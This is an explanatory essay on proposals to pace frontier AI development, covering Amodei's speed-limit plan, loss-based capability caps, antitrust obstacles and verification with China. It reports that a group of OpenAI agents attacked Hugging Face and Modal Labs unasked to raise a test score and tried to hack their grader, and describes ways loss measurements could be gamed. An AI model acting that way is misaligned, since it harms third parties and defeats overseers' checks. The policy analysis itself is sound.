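An evaluator inside an AI company can report that the company's safety work is falling behind, but the company may still believe it cannot slow down alone. Proposals to pace AI development would slow the leading companies together, so that safety research has time to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies in one country, or worldwide, may develop AI above a given level of capability. Unlike a pause, pacing lets development continue.

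### How the idea reached company leaders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Two months later, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

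By the summer of 2026, AI was doing enough AI research to raise the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build the next one faster. A group of OpenAI's agents then attacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to attack these targets. Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet. After the attack, Sam Altman said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

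In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole frontier deliberately, because "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no single actor was willing to stop alone, which is the social dilemma in the four-company example.

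In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Amodei published his own plan that month. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported it within hours, but Nvidia's head disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

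### Amodei's plan and the case for stopping

The plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has since brought in. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their export controls.

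In November, Amodei turned the domestic part into an outline for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Besides requiring embedded evaluators, the law would:

- require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally
- let government or licensed testers block a release or a training run
- make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
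- block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for capability research. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If a company finishes a stronger model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for about 12% of the time until its successor arrives, and a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range, for more than 60%.

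Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to expect the six-week delay to cost the company much. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

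He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also prefers pacing to a pause, because a country that stops may have to start again from a worse position.

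People who want to stop AI development disagree with those who would only slow it mainly about how close researchers are to solving alignment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban because nobody knows how to align an AI far more capable than people, so slowing down would only postpone the disaster. A ban is also easier to check than a limit on capability growth, because any large training run would break it and inspectors would not have to measure how capable the model was.

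Amodei is right that a worldwide pause is infeasible today, since no government has offered one and nobody could verify it. But his own plan ends in an agreement with China that would also need inspectors. Feasibility is therefore a weaker reason to prefer pacing than his belief that a year or two of research would be enough, though nobody can test that belief yet.

### A limit based on perplexity

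Any speed limit needs a speedometer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed one that companies already use in their research. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before, so a lower figure is better. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

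perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product of the probabilities is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

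Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pretraining works by reducing it. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures, which correspond to these perplexities if he used natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
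| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included this in a broader proposal on 30 November to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

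Loss has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it reflects the ways companies keep finding to get more from the same computing power. Some laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in a single training run, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

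Choosing the number would still be difficult. Perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between an early chatbot and a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could use past models to describe which abilities came with a given loss, but would be guessing about the next model.

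### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

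| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o1 or o3 but scored below both, which had more training in reasoning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If companies had adopted a cap near GPT-4's loss in 2023, it would have done little to hold back the reasoning models that followed.

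One estimate suggests that, under a cap, a gain in AI capabilities that normally takes two years would take almost four. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, they gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most that a cap could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Those companies would have a strong incentive to put more effort into methods that the cap didn't restrict.

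Kaplan also argues that companies could change a model's measured loss without changing what the model can do. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable. A less obvious trick would be to mix random noise into the model's predictions during the test. About 14% noise would raise the loss from 0.76 to 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. An evaluator with full access to the model could probably catch that, but small changes to the training data or the test format would be harder to spot.

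Even honestly reported losses are hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so readers can compare only the shapes of their curves, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. If a word is one token for one model and three for another, their losses per token will differ even if both give the word the same probability. This problem looks solvable, since Ivanov corrected for the different tokens and tested every model on text from after its training data ended. An outside evaluator with access to each company's models could do the same.

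Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", a phrase that The Rupture Brief (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. The worry is reasonable, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its reward. But OpenAI found that better pretraining helps models to reason without words, so a cap might keep their written reasoning useful for longer. Nobody has compared the dangers of more reinforcement learning with those of better pretraining.

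Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That would close the largest gap in OpenAI's proposal, though it would also give companies more figures to dispute. Loss could still provide an early warning, because researchers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning.

### Coordination among American companies

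Companies that agree to a shared limit could be sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they generally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons, and Felstead warns that a court might see a coordinated pause this way.

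The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, much higher if they sign an agreement to pause, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a common auditor. Notice, inspection and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but they would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt the limits individually is probably safer in court, but it leaves each company free to withdraw.

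Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A company that lost a case could have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. Companies were worried about antitrust law before they began to discuss slowing down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside them that working together on safety would draw the attention of antitrust regulators.

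Federal guidance on safety agreements would reduce the antitrust risk, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. A law that required companies to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the problem, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. It would also address the objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company currently in the lead.

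Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest four forms that a federal rule could take:

| Rule | Example | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary halt | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers. | Whether any computing power goes to training. |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% goes to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work that the company publishes. | Computing records, and whether the company has published the code and results. |
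| A limit on AI researchers | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. | Which model did which research. |
| A maximum level of risk | Each company keeps the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. | Independent assessments of the risk. |

They recommend starting with the simplest rule and choosing only one of the two in the middle. The minimum shares would leave 5% of computing power for everything else. These shares would also avoid much of the dispute over what counts as safety research, because inspectors would check whether a company had published its work, not its purpose. A company would gain little from disguising capability research as safety research if its rivals could read the results. They consider the maximum level of risk the ideal rule, but nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably. The example of 1% a month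 is also less strict than it looks, because it adds up to about 11% over a year.

Lifland and colleagues believe that the government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. This is plausible for a halt or a waiting period, because evaluators with access to a company's systems could already see whether a large training run was under way and which models its staff were using. It is less plausible for a precise limit on capability, which still needs metrics that companies cannot easily manipulate.

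The main obstacle is political. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures such as the White House accord, and Parekh writes that "Washington called it a hoax" after Amodei's September essay. Leicht nevertheless expects the government to try pacing at some point, as progress speeds up and incidents continue, and warns that it will choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. An example of such preparation is the railway bills that Congress had ready before the Chatsworth crash.

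### Agreement with China

A rule that bound only American companies would slow China too, though probably by less. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, and some may steal American methods or models. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. But Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait set American companies back another three months with each generation of models, and China did not slow down, the lead would disappear within two to four generations.

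An agreement would avoid this only if each country could tell whether the other was keeping it. Some of the checks this requires are possible today. Satellites can photograph large data centres, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments can track many of those chips. Inspectors could also visit a data centre and count its chips, if the host country let them in. A 1987 treaty allowed similar visits. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, and inspectors from Moscow did the same at a missile factory in Utah.

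Inspectors would find a training run much harder to recognise than a missile. Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it is using them for. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from ordinary use, because in both cases the model spends much of its time writing answers. Inspectors also could not concentrate only on the largest data centres. At typical efficiency, about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than that.

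In 2023, Yo Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are used for. Chips would occasionally record the state of the model they are training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they led to the recorded states. Repeating 22 parts would give a 90% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 10% of the record, but inspectors would have to repeat about 230 for the same chance if only 1% were falsified.

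This could work for data centres that a country had declared, but not for secret ones. Both governments would also have to trust the recording equipment, and inspectors would need a way to check the training without being able to copy the model. These are still research problems, and so is finding a capability test that two rival governments would accept. Even OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet agree on one.

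So far, China's government has supported international discussion of AI risks but not this kind of inspection. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and agreed with the United States in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 it proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency and build some trust, but it would not limit anyone's AI capabilities or let inspectors into a data centre.

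China would also have reason to distrust a limit proposed by the country in the lead, since the limit might preserve that lead. Relaxing export controls on chips might persuade China to accept one, but Amodei wants to keep those controls while negotiating. The controls probably slow China down, but they also encourage it to make more of its own chips, which other governments would find harder to count.

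### The four answers and the grades

| Question | Limits within the United States | An agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Congress, and every American frontier developer. | Both governments, and every developer in either country that could cross the limit. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A developer gives up speed but loses little to American rivals under the same rule. It may lose some of its lead over China. | Each country gives up a chance to get ahead, and lets foreign inspectors see sensitive sites. Both reduce the risk of a catastrophe. |
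| How many must act together? | All American frontier developers. | At least two states, and any others that could host a frontier developer. |
| Who can check and enforce? | Federal agencies, with evaluators inside the companies, could check a halt or a waiting period. Precise capability limits need better measures. | Nobody yet. Governments can count many chips and find large data centres, but cannot reliably tell what the chips are doing. |

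Limits within the United States get a C. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own, but a company that waited months would lose much of its lead unless its rivals had to wait too. A federal law could make all of them wait and would remove most of the antitrust problem. The grade would rise to a B only if companies began to wait much longer without a law, and the first sign of that would be OpenAI or Google matching Anthropic's 14 days.

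An agreement with China gets a D. It would get a C if both governments had used real data centres to test a way of detecting forbidden training without exposing the models, and had a body that could carry out the inspections.
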